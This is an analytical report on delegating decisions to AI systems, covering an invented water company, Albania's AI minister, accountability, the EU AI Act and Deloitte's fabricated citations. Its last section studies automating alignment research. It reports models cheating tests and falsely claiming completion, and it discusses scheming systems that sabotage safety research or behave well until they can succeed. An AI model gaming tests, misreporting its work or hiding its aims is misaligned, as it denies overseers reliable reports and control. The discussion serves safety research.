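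Finally, people who must live with a decision may want it made by someone they can question, and perhaps vote out. But human decisions can be corrupt, and a published rule that treats everyone alike may deserve more trust than an official's private judgement. This argument for rules is strongest when people have already agreed on the rule and it only needs to be applied. It doesn't justify letting an AI system choose whose streets get new pipes first when nobody has agreed on what would be fair.

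### Four degrees of delegation

These objections have most force against handing over a whole strategic choice. A company can delegate less than that.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggests options | Judge them and choose | Ordinary checks on each option |
| Rank | Orders the options and forecasts their results | Choose, usually from near the top | Its recorded forecasts beat a simple rule |
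| Decide within limits | Makes choices of a set kind, up to a set size | Set the limits, audit a sample and handle exceptions | It does at least as well as people in parallel running, and people can undo its choices |
| Decide outright | Makes the choice, whatever its size | Set the goal and keep the power to stop it | A long record on the same kind of choice, and a worst loss that the company can survive |

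*Recorded forecasts* come first because they take little effort. The AI system gives each option a probability of success, and someone stores the forecasts where nobody can edit them. Each forecast's score is (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy, so the company needs a baseline. In the water company's case, 19% of the schemes that pass the screen succeed. Anyone who forecasts 19% for all of them will average 0.154, so the AI system's forecasts add something only if its average is lower than that.

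In *parallel running*, the AI system and the managers decide the same questions separately, and only the managers' choices take effect. The company learns from the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on one choice in five, the company needs about 185 choices to collect 37 disagreements. This takes two weeks for a company that issues 5,000 repair orders a year, and a crew that digs up the road can often see which choice was right. It would take more than 90 years for strategic choices if the company makes two a year.

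*Spending limits* have to cover the total as well as each choice. A limit of £5,000 per repair order won't prevent a faulty map from causing 1,000 bad orders, which could cost £5 million.

*Reversibility* depends on how quickly the company notices a mistake as well as how quickly it can undo it:

loss before recovery = weekly loss × (weeks to notice + weeks to undo)

A bad pressure schedule that wastes £20,000 a week costs £100,000 if it takes four weeks to notice and one to correct. If nobody notices for three years, it costs about £3.1 million, even though correcting it still takes only a week.

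A *stop rule* returns the choice to people automatically, without anyone having to argue for it first. Suppose the company expects 10% of the AI system's orders to be bad and checks them in random batches of 20. It could stop the system whenever a batch contains five or more bad orders. A batch would trigger the rule 4% of the time if the true rate is still 10%, and 76% of the time if it has risen to 30%.

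Passing these tests qualifies one system for one kind of choice. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran inside software designed for programmers, so changing the surrounding software can matter as much as changing the model. After either change, the company should move the system down one degree of delegation until it passes the tests again.

The company should also test for sycophancy before relying on a ranking. It can submit the same options twice, with a note saying that the chief executive favours new mains the first time and pressure control the second. If the ranking changes to match the note, it repeats the company's own view and isn't independent advice.

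### What the water company should delegate

The repair orders suit the third degree. They are small, frequent and mostly reversible, so the company can test the system in parallel, cap its spending and audit a sample. Any order that could burst an old main should still go to a person.

The company should use the AI system only to rank the 200 leakage schemes. The expert can then start with the highest-ranked schemes while the company compares the system's forecasts with the early results.

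The managers may want to go further and let the system roll out any scheme it gives an 85% chance of working. An untested rollout becomes better than a trial at 80%, so this would be justified if the forecasts could be trusted. To show with 95% confidence that such forecasts come true more than 80% of the time, the company would need 14 successes out of 14. Even if run simultaneously, the trials would take three years and cost £28 million. The successes would also be weaker evidence than they seemed if all 14 schemes relied on the same faulty map.

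The benefit of going further depends on how much value is lost by waiting. If waiting doesn't reduce a scheme's value, rolling out one with an 85% chance of working is worth only £0.5 million more than running a trial first. If the three-year wait takes 40% off the value of a working scheme, the difference is £7.3 million. The managers will therefore feel the most pressure to trust the forecasts when outcomes take longest to arrive, which is also when the system has the shortest record.

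The choice between new mains and pressure control should stay with the board. The AI system can propose versions of each plan, write the strongest case against each and record its forecasts. The board should decide what a litre saved is worth before it sees which plan that value favours.

The company should also ask for a less strategic version. For example, it could control the pressure in a tenth of the network for two years and replace only the worst mains. This would cause some delay, but it would turn part of a single irreversible choice into several smaller ones, some of which the company could later delegate. Where a wrong choice could do irreversible harm, as in some AI safety research, a record of small successes doesn't justify letting the AI decide outright.

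### What Albania delegated to its AI minister

In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister to fight corruption in public procurement. The government later described a much smaller role than deciding who wins government contracts, which is what the title suggests Diella does.

AI use in public procurement was still only a plan in October 2026, when Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had said it would begin in the autumn. A government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government launched a new system of centralised purchasing in November, which Diella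 presented in a video message. According to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said at the launch that technology would support every step but decisions would remain human. He also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

By the government's own account, people still choose the winners. Diella has a minister's title and has presented a policy, but the government describes it as an assistant, a role that falls short of even the third degree of delegation.

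Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, makes the more serious charge that Diella is a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders and links to a criminal group, according to 24 ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt. Even an unbiased AI evaluator would leave opportunities for corruption, because whoever writes a tender can demand a feature that only one firm sells, and whoever maintains the software can change how it scores the bids.

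If Albania wants to delegate the choice of winners, tenders for standard goods such as office paper would be a sensible place to start. There are many of them, each is fairly small, and a losing bidder can complain before the government has spent much. The government could publish the AI system's ranking before officials choose, so that anyone could count how often officials depart from it and ask them why.

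## Settling who answers for the decision

Suppose the invented water company adopts an AI-proposed schedule for finding and repairing leaks. Three years later, leakage has not fallen and the company has lost £10 million. An old map gave the wrong ages for many pipes, so crews had been searching the wrong streets. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the failure, who can explain the decision, or who has to pay.

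The causes are easy to find. The AI system proposed the schedule, someone drew the faulty map, the expert passed the scheme and the operations director approved it. Explaining the decision requires a person who knows which alternatives the company had and why it preferred this one. The AI system can write an explanation, but it may not match how the system arrived at the schedule. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss, and a contract can place it on someone who had no part in the decision, such as an insurer.

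When results come quickly, the people who caused a mistake can usually explain it and be held responsible for it. A manager who sends a crew to the wrong street can say why within the hour. This is less likely when results take three years. If each of the four people involved has a 15% chance of leaving in any given year, there is only a 14% chance that all four will still be there after three years. The developer may also have withdrawn the AI model by then, so nobody can rerun it. The company is still liable, but it may have nobody left who can explain what went wrong.

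The volume of decisions can have the same effect much sooner. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, quotes Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne, who says there can be so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". A director who approves 200 schemes in four hours spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and could explain almost none of them despite having signed for them all.

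### Blame for people with little control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a nearby person takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and received much of the blame.

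The water company's expert could easily end up in the same position. The expert had eight hours, a faulty map and no authority to have a pipe dug up and inspected. Before blaming a reviewer, the company should ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to prevent the failure. If not, disciplining the reviewer would not correct the map.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame "the AI" when a manager with full authority ignored a warning. By the same test of time, information and authority, the manager is responsible, because the manager had all three.

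### Do human oversight rules help?

Many laws and policies respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable.

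A government agency might want to use an algorithm that sometimes wrongly cuts off people's benefits. When critics object, the agency replies that an official will review every case. The objection then loses its force, even though the official rarely changes a decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the case. Green argues that the oversight rule has therefore helped the agency adopt a system it might otherwise have had to drop. Green would instead require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

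The best defence of oversight rules is that a reviewer can be useful without catching most errors. If an agency is going to use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who does as well as the people in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues removes 39% of the errors. But if the agency uses the algorithm for twice as many decisions because there is a reviewer, the number of uncorrected errors is 22% higher than it would have been without one. At a 39% success rate, the rule reduces errors only if it increases use by less than about 64%. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how much more readily people adopt a system because a human is nominally in charge, which is hard to measure.

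A reviewer also gives the person affected someone to talk to. An official can learn that a claimant missed an appointment because of an emergency operation, a fact that may not be in the algorithm's data.

A well-written rule can put the burden on the organisation. If the law requires the company to give its expert enough time, training and authority, a company that allowed ten minutes per scheme has itself broken the law, and the expert has a defence. This answers much of Elish's concern, provided a regulator checks how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how often they overrule the system. Green's criticism seems right for rules that only require a person to be present, but it is much weaker against rules that require proof the person can do the job, which are close to what Green recommends.

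### Judging a decision once the result is known

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and probably lengthen his life, though 8% of patients die from it. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. They still rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the outcome was good.

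The effect also appeared when students rated how competent the decision-maker was, or how willing they would be to let that person decide for them. When judging gambles for money, students thought less of a choice if the option not taken would have paid off. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

Suppose ten directors of water companies each roll out an untested scheme with a 19% chance of working, and ten others each roll out one with an 85% chance. On the report's invented figures, the first ten decisions lose an average of £4.3 million each, and the other ten gain an average of £15.5 million each. But about two of the reckless directors will succeed, and one or two of the sensible ones will fail. A board that judges by results will reward those reckless directors and blame those sensible ones.

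Directors who expect this will protect themselves. A director who would be blamed for a failed rollout but not for a slow trial would run a trial even on an 85% scheme, although the delay could cost the company millions.

Results do carry some information about the quality of a decision. If the board thinks its director is equally likely to be either kind, one failure raises the chance that the director is reckless from 50% to 84%. Baron and Hershey's students couldn't justify their ratings this way, because they already knew the odds. A board can put itself in the students' position by recording the odds at the time of the decision.

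A fair judgment of a decision depends on what the decision-maker could have known at the time, including facts that nobody had bothered to find out. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company could have checked its map by digging a few holes for £5,000, and there was a 2% chance that the map was wrong in a way that would lose £10 million. The expected loss was £200,000, so skipping the holes was careless, even if the map later turned out to be right. But nobody should blame the director if a housing estate that no one had proposed at the time overloaded the pipes two years later.

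### What the company should write down

Judging the decision fairly in three years requires a record made now, because people who know how something ended tend to remember it as more predictable than it was. Here is an invented example of what the water company might write about the repair schedule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Roll out scheme 114, a new schedule for finding and repairing leaks, without a full trial. 3 March 2027. |
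| Options considered | 200 AI-generated schemes, of which 47 passed the screen. For scheme 114: a three-year trial first, or keeping the present schedule. |
| Checks and known error rates | Network model: passes 20% of bad schemes, rejects 10% of good ones. Expert review: 10% and 20%. One-month test of night flow: 20% and 20%, but with only 20 failed schemes on record, the rate for bad schemes could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. |
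| Forecast | 88% chance of saving at least 3.6 million litres a day by March 2030. |
| Dissent | The network engineer says 72%, because the network model and the expert both relied on the same pipe map, and wants a trial first. Overruled because waiting would take 40% off the scheme's value. |
| Approved by | Operations director, who had the authority to order a trial or test digs. |
| Time spent | Expert, 8 hours. Director, 90 minutes. |
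| Evidence kept | AI model version, instructions, full output and test data, until 2037. |
| Look back | 3 March 2030, by whoever is then head of audit. |

The 88% comes from the base rate and the error rates. Before any checks, the odds that a scheme works are 1 to 19. Each pass multiplies the odds by the share of good schemes that the check passes, divided by the share of bad ones:

odds = (1/19) × (0.9/0.2) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.8/0.2) = 7.6 to 1, or 88%

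This calculation assumes the three checks are independent. The engineer objects that the expert, working from the same map as the model, would pass about 30% of the bad schemes the model had already passed, not 10%. Using 30% lowers the answer to 72%. A trial would then be slightly better if waiting cost nothing, but with the 40% penalty the rollout is worth £5 million more. The director therefore had a decent reason to overrule the engineer.

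The record also shows that nobody checked the map, although the engineer had raised the problem and the director could have ordered the test digs. If the scheme fails because of the map, the person looking back in 2030 can criticise the director for that omission without pretending that the failure was certain.

One failure wouldn't prove the 88% forecast wrong, since 12% of such schemes should fail. But if the company has ten records with forecasts of about 88% and four or more of the schemes fail, the forecasts were probably too high. If they were right, that many failures would happen only about 2% of the time.

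The record lists the time spent so that readers can spot rubber-stamping, and the approval so that they can see whether the approver had any real control. The duty to look back at the decision belongs to a post because the person who holds that post today may leave. The company should also store the record where nobody can edit it, since an AI system could write a convincing one afterwards.

A written objection can embarrass the company in court, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes one. If the company punishes people for what an honest record contains, it will soon get records with no dissent and no forecast below 95%. It should instead punish people for omitting or altering records. For small, frequent decisions such as the repair orders, it is enough to log each decision automatically and audit a sample.

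### What the law requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

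None of this applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, such as machinery, that already have to meet EU safety rules.

The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, so a water company in the EU would have to examine closely what its AI system does. The Act covers safety components in the supply of water, and its preamble mentions systems for monitoring water pressure. A system that monitors for dangerous pressure may well fall into this category, but one that only ranks leakage schemes probably does not.

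The six-month minimum for logs suits a decision whose results appear quickly. A company that kept its logs for only six months could delete them two and a half years before it learned whether the repair schedule had worked. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but not of decisions based on AI systems for critical infrastructure.

Breaching these duties can lead to fines, but the fines don't compensate anyone for a loss. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't cover the company's £10 million loss. Most claims under the directive expire ten years after the product goes on sale.

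Three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The Act would require developers of the most advanced AI to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Violations would carry civil penalties, which normally go to the government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, so its wording may change.

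Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, under which third parties could sue AI developers more easily (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals seem designed for outsiders, such as a household whose home floods because an AI agent opened a valve that nobody had told it to touch. The water company, as a customer that read an AI's proposal and chose to follow it, would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

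### Deloitte's partial refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist and misquoted a court case.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the report. It credited his colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field. Rudge thought the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), and he alerted the press. On 22 August a journalist contacted the department, which wrote to Deloitte that afternoon asking for an answer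 by the end of the day.

In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said that its staff had used AI tools just before delivering the report, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. It said that these staff had all been trained in using AI responsibly. They had reviewed the output as its policies required, it said, and had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive gave a different account in a letter of apology, in which Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

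Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it had approved AI tools only for analysing computer code. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew what had caused the errors. The employment department replied that nobody had told it that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement.

The department demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, and Deloitte did. The refund was A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and taxpayers still paid the rest. Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund. HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner in charge was to leave the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December 2025 officials were also reviewing Deloitte's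 place on the list of approved government suppliers.

The case moved quickly because the errors were easy to prove. Anyone can look for a book in a library catalogue, and someone pointed out the errors seven weeks after the date of the report. It will take much longer to find out whether the report's recommendations improve the welfare system, and the refund didn't depend on that. Deloitte says the corrections didn't affect its findings. Rudge objects that replacing the invented references with new ones doesn't show that the original claims were based on evidence. That seems fair, because a claim that stays the same when its source turns out not to exist must have come from somewhere else.

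### Sign-off, liability, insurance and audit

The water company can use four arrangements to make someone answer for an AI-assisted decision. All four weaken when harm takes years to appear.

| Arrangement | What it rewards | How it fails when harm appears years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal sign-off | Care, but also avoiding anything that might look bad | The signer has left, or never had much control |
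| Company liability | Preventing losses that a victim can prove | The evidence has gone, the claim has expired or the company can't pay |
| Insurance | Whatever lowers the premium | The insurer had no past losses to go by, or the cover has ended |
| Outside audit | Passing the audit and, for the auditor, keeping the client | The auditor saw the procedures but not the result |

Personal sign-off works best when the signer can change the decision and still has something to lose when the result is known. The company could hold back part of the director's bonus until the look-back date, even if the director has left by then. It should base the payment on the quality of the recorded decision, because paying by result would bring back outcome bias. It shouldn't hold back the expert's pay if the expert had no power to refuse the scheme.

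A company remains liable even when the people involved leave. But suppose a scheme will do £10 million of damage to customers' homes in ten years' time, and the customers will have a 30% chance of proving the cause. At an interest rate of 7%, that liability costs the company only £1.5 million in today's money, compared with £5.1 million if it were certain to pay. A company that looks only at its own costs would therefore refuse to spend £2 million to prevent the damage. Keeping records for longer would help by making the cause easier to prove, which is one reason a company might prefer not to keep them.

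Firms can also limit their liability in advance. Deloitte's letters to the Australian government state in a footer that a scheme under professional standards law limits its liability. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte C$1.6 million for a health staffing plan that contained at least four non-existent citations. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the province's accounting regulator found it had no power to investigate. The contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Before signing, a buyer should find out which legal entity will answer for the work and up to what amount.

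An insurer can pay even when the company can't, and it has good reason to demand decision records and known error rates before setting a price. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become one of the scarce and valuable services in the economy. But the premium is hard to set. If 12% of schemes fail and each failure costs £10 million, the fair premium is £1.2 million per scheme, but nobody will know the failure rate until many schemes have run for three years. Until then the insurer has to rely on proxies, much as the company does.

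Shared errors are a further problem for insurers. An insurer covering ten water companies with such schemes would pay £12 million on average. If all ten companies relied on the same AI model and it made the same mistake for each of them, the insurer could owe £100 million at once. Many professional liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is running. A company whose insurer declines to renew in the second year could have no cover when the harm appears in the third. Policies that also cover later claims can ruin the insurer. Asbestos claims arrived decades after insurers had sold the cover and helped bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the 1990s.

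Governments have most recently turned to outside audit. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can find problems before anyone gets hurt, which the other three arrangements do only indirectly. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor may be using the same AI tools. Deloitte's Australian report was an independent assurance review, and an academic who had not been hired to check it found its errors. In June 2025 Britain's accounting regulator warned that the largest audit firms were failing to monitor how AI affected audit quality, according to Paoli.

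The water company should accept liability to its customers no matter who signed off on the decision, and buy insurance for losses it couldn't survive. The director should answer for whether the decision was reasonable given the recorded evidence, and the expert for having done an honest review in the time allowed. The company should also pay an auditor to read a random sample of decision records every year, including decisions that turned out well or have no result yet. If it investigated only failures, it would never question a director who rolled out a scheme with a 19% chance of success and got lucky, and that director would probably do the same again.

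## Checking AI safety research when a failed trial is unacceptable

The hypothetical water company can compensate its customers for a bad leakage scheme and then try another. Liability, insurance and audit depend on someone still being able to repair the damage or pay for it, which developers of very advanced AI may not be able to assume.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that AI may need to do much of this research itself. Once AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable, a small number of human safety researchers could be too slow to keep up. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe what such a plan might look like:

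1. Build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other AI systems. Confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Have the agents and human researchers study the next, more capable generation and estimate the probability that it is not scheming.
3. If that probability is high enough, deploy the new generation and let it help to assess the one after it.
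4. Hand over the main responsibility for the research once agents do all of it better than people.

Each assessment relies on the one before. If ten assessments in a row each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. That system would then help to assess its successor, so one error could lead to more.

Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if the first agents have no hidden objective but their research is convincing and wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: the agents could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or everyone could know that nobody had found a way to make the next system safe.

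### Why deployment is not an acceptable test

Deploying the system is the only full trial of a safety assessment, and if the assessment is wrong, the harm could be irreversible. A staged rollout may not be much safer, because a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed.

Researchers therefore use proxies. They test whether a model answers honestly, build small models with deliberate faults to see whether a method detects them, and look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real system. A plausible proxy can mislead, as one did with heart drugs.

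Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. Carlsmith makes a similar point about research that makes AI more capable. Developers can restart a training run if an AI system's mistake ruins it, but they may not get another chance if the mistake is in the argument for releasing a dangerous system.

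Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe of this kind is, and not every test of today's models needs this much caution. According to Bowkis and colleagues, misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. They worry that methods tested on such models may stop working on systems more capable than people.

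### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, thinks people can delegate a lot of this work because checking is usually easier than producing. He has written that "it's easier to review papers than to write them," that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them more easily than they can write it.

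John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a counterexample from computer science in which checking is harder than producing. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and ends, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano replies that a checker doesn't have to deal with arbitrary programs. If he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't follow, he wrote, "I'm just going to send it back." A checker that accepted only programs with no loops or recursive calls would never accept one that runs forever. It would reject many good programs, but that is a minor drawback if the generator can write a simpler one.

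This works as long as there is a good option that the checker can follow. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the solution for a system much smarter than people may depend on concepts that people can't grasp. A strict checker would then reject everything, which would be safe in itself but would put the developers under pressure to relax the standard.

Reviewers can send back an option they don't understand, so Wentworth is more worried about one that looks simple but isn't, which they may wrongly believe they understand. Christiano replies that people usually recognise a hidden flaw once someone points it out. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly with that help. He wrote that it is "quite easy to verify a correct claim that code has a security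 problem", and that AI systems could make such claims.

Wentworth objects that people wouldn't notice flaws that are too hard for them to verify, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. He also mentions juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the flaws in the other's case. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take an hour to verify, then ten hours, then a hundred, to see whether hard cases exist. This seems better than arguing about flaws nobody has seen, because it would produce a measurement.

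In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find it bad in some way that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may hold the user's neck at a slight angle, and the resulting soreness can take some work to trace. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects delegated safety research to have the same kind of faults, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for.

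Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, because checking something can be easier than producing it without being easy. A buyer who misses a fault in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build a better one. Another critic said the essay was "not a good characterization of Paul's views", and Wentworth himself calls it a best guess.

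Shah is right about the claim, but the distinction doesn't show that people can check safety research well enough. Delegating the work makes sense if checking it takes less work than producing it, but releasing the result requires checks that are reliable in absolute terms. Wentworth argues that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI.

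He illustrates this with a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product doesn't work, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part caused the failure.

Shah also has an argument for delegation that depends much less on checking. Suppose people have a system twice as smart as they are and must align one four times as smart. If they have aligned the first system, its help should improve their chances with the second. If they haven't, more research by people alone probably won't save them. The argument assumes they can't slow AI development. If they can, they could use the extra time to check the first system better.

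### Where Christiano and Wentworth really part

They had identified a more basic disagreement in an online discussion in 2022. Wentworth asked people to imagine every possible ten-page proposal for alignment. He argued that proposals that look good but are bad must far outnumber those that look good and are good, so a system that searches for whatever looks good will almost always find a bad one.

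Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to proposals written by people, and those aren't nearly all worthless. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can trust the process as well as the text. Christiano thought that how well people can evaluate such work "absolutely determines" whether delegating it is easier than doing it. Wentworth thought that better evaluation would change little until it was almost perfect, and he agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

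Wentworth's counting argument is about the base rate of right proposals. Suppose a generator produced 1,000 persuasive but wrong proposals for every right one. Reviewers who passed every right proposal and only 1% of the wrong ones would still pass ten wrong proposals for each right one. They would have to pass only 0.1% of the wrong ones for a passing proposal to be even as likely to be right as wrong.

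If the generator searches only for proposals that reviewers will approve, Wentworth's conclusion seems hard to avoid. But the share of its proposals that are right depends on how developers trained it, and nobody has shown that real systems produce close to 1,000 wrong proposals for each right one. Christiano accepts that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. He expects the balance to shift quickly once reviewers have plenty of time and well-informed critics. Researchers could test this by planting errors in proposals and varying how long reviewers have to find them.

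### Why the errors that remain are the ones people miss

Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that all alignment research is hard to check. Writing the code for an experiment, for instance, is a crisp task. The trouble comes from the hard-to-supervise tasks, which people tend to misjudge. They give three examples:

- judging what a result on a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about the real system
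- combining many pieces of related evidence into one probability
- deciding which lines of research deserve more effort

Crisp tasks often involve such judgements. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, set up a situation, interpret what the model does and decide how to present the results. In the early stages of automation, people would still make the most important judgements. Later, agents would propose the measures of safety and write the assessments, and people would act more like a funding body reading reports from the researchers it supports.

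Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. Training would then remove nine out of ten obvious errors but leave most of the subtle ones, because reviewers rarely penalise them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors made | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors made | 10 | 10 |
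| Errors that reviewers catch | 91 | 10 |
| Obvious errors that survive | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors that survive | 9 | 9 |

The training was worthwhile because it cut the number of errors that get past reviewers by 47%, from 19 to 10. Nearly all of the remaining 10 are subtle. Reviewers also catch 89% fewer errors than before, but judging the training by that figure would overstate how much the research improved. The training could also do harm if it taught agents to turn obvious errors into subtle ones, a possibility this example leaves out.

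Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily fix that but might never think to look for it. Agents may also design the metrics that other agents try to improve, and a hidden flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it.

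Evidence from earlier in 2026 supports part of this argument. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can misbehave when they can't succeed honestly, but they don't measure how many errors would survive careful review. Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

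### Ten studies that share an assumption

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of studies even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. An error in that theory could weaken the evidence from all ten.

In this example, the system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't, so a favourable result is twice as likely for a safe system. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises the probability to 99.9%.

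Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result whether or not the system is safe. The calculation becomes:

P(ten favourable, if safe) = 0.8^10 = 0.107

P(ten favourable, if unsafe) = (0.8 × 0.4^10) + (0.2 × 0.8^10) = 0.0216

P(safe, given ten favourable) = 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.0216) = 83%

More studies of the same kind barely help:

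| Favourable studies | Chance of safety if they are independent | Chance of safety if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 83% |

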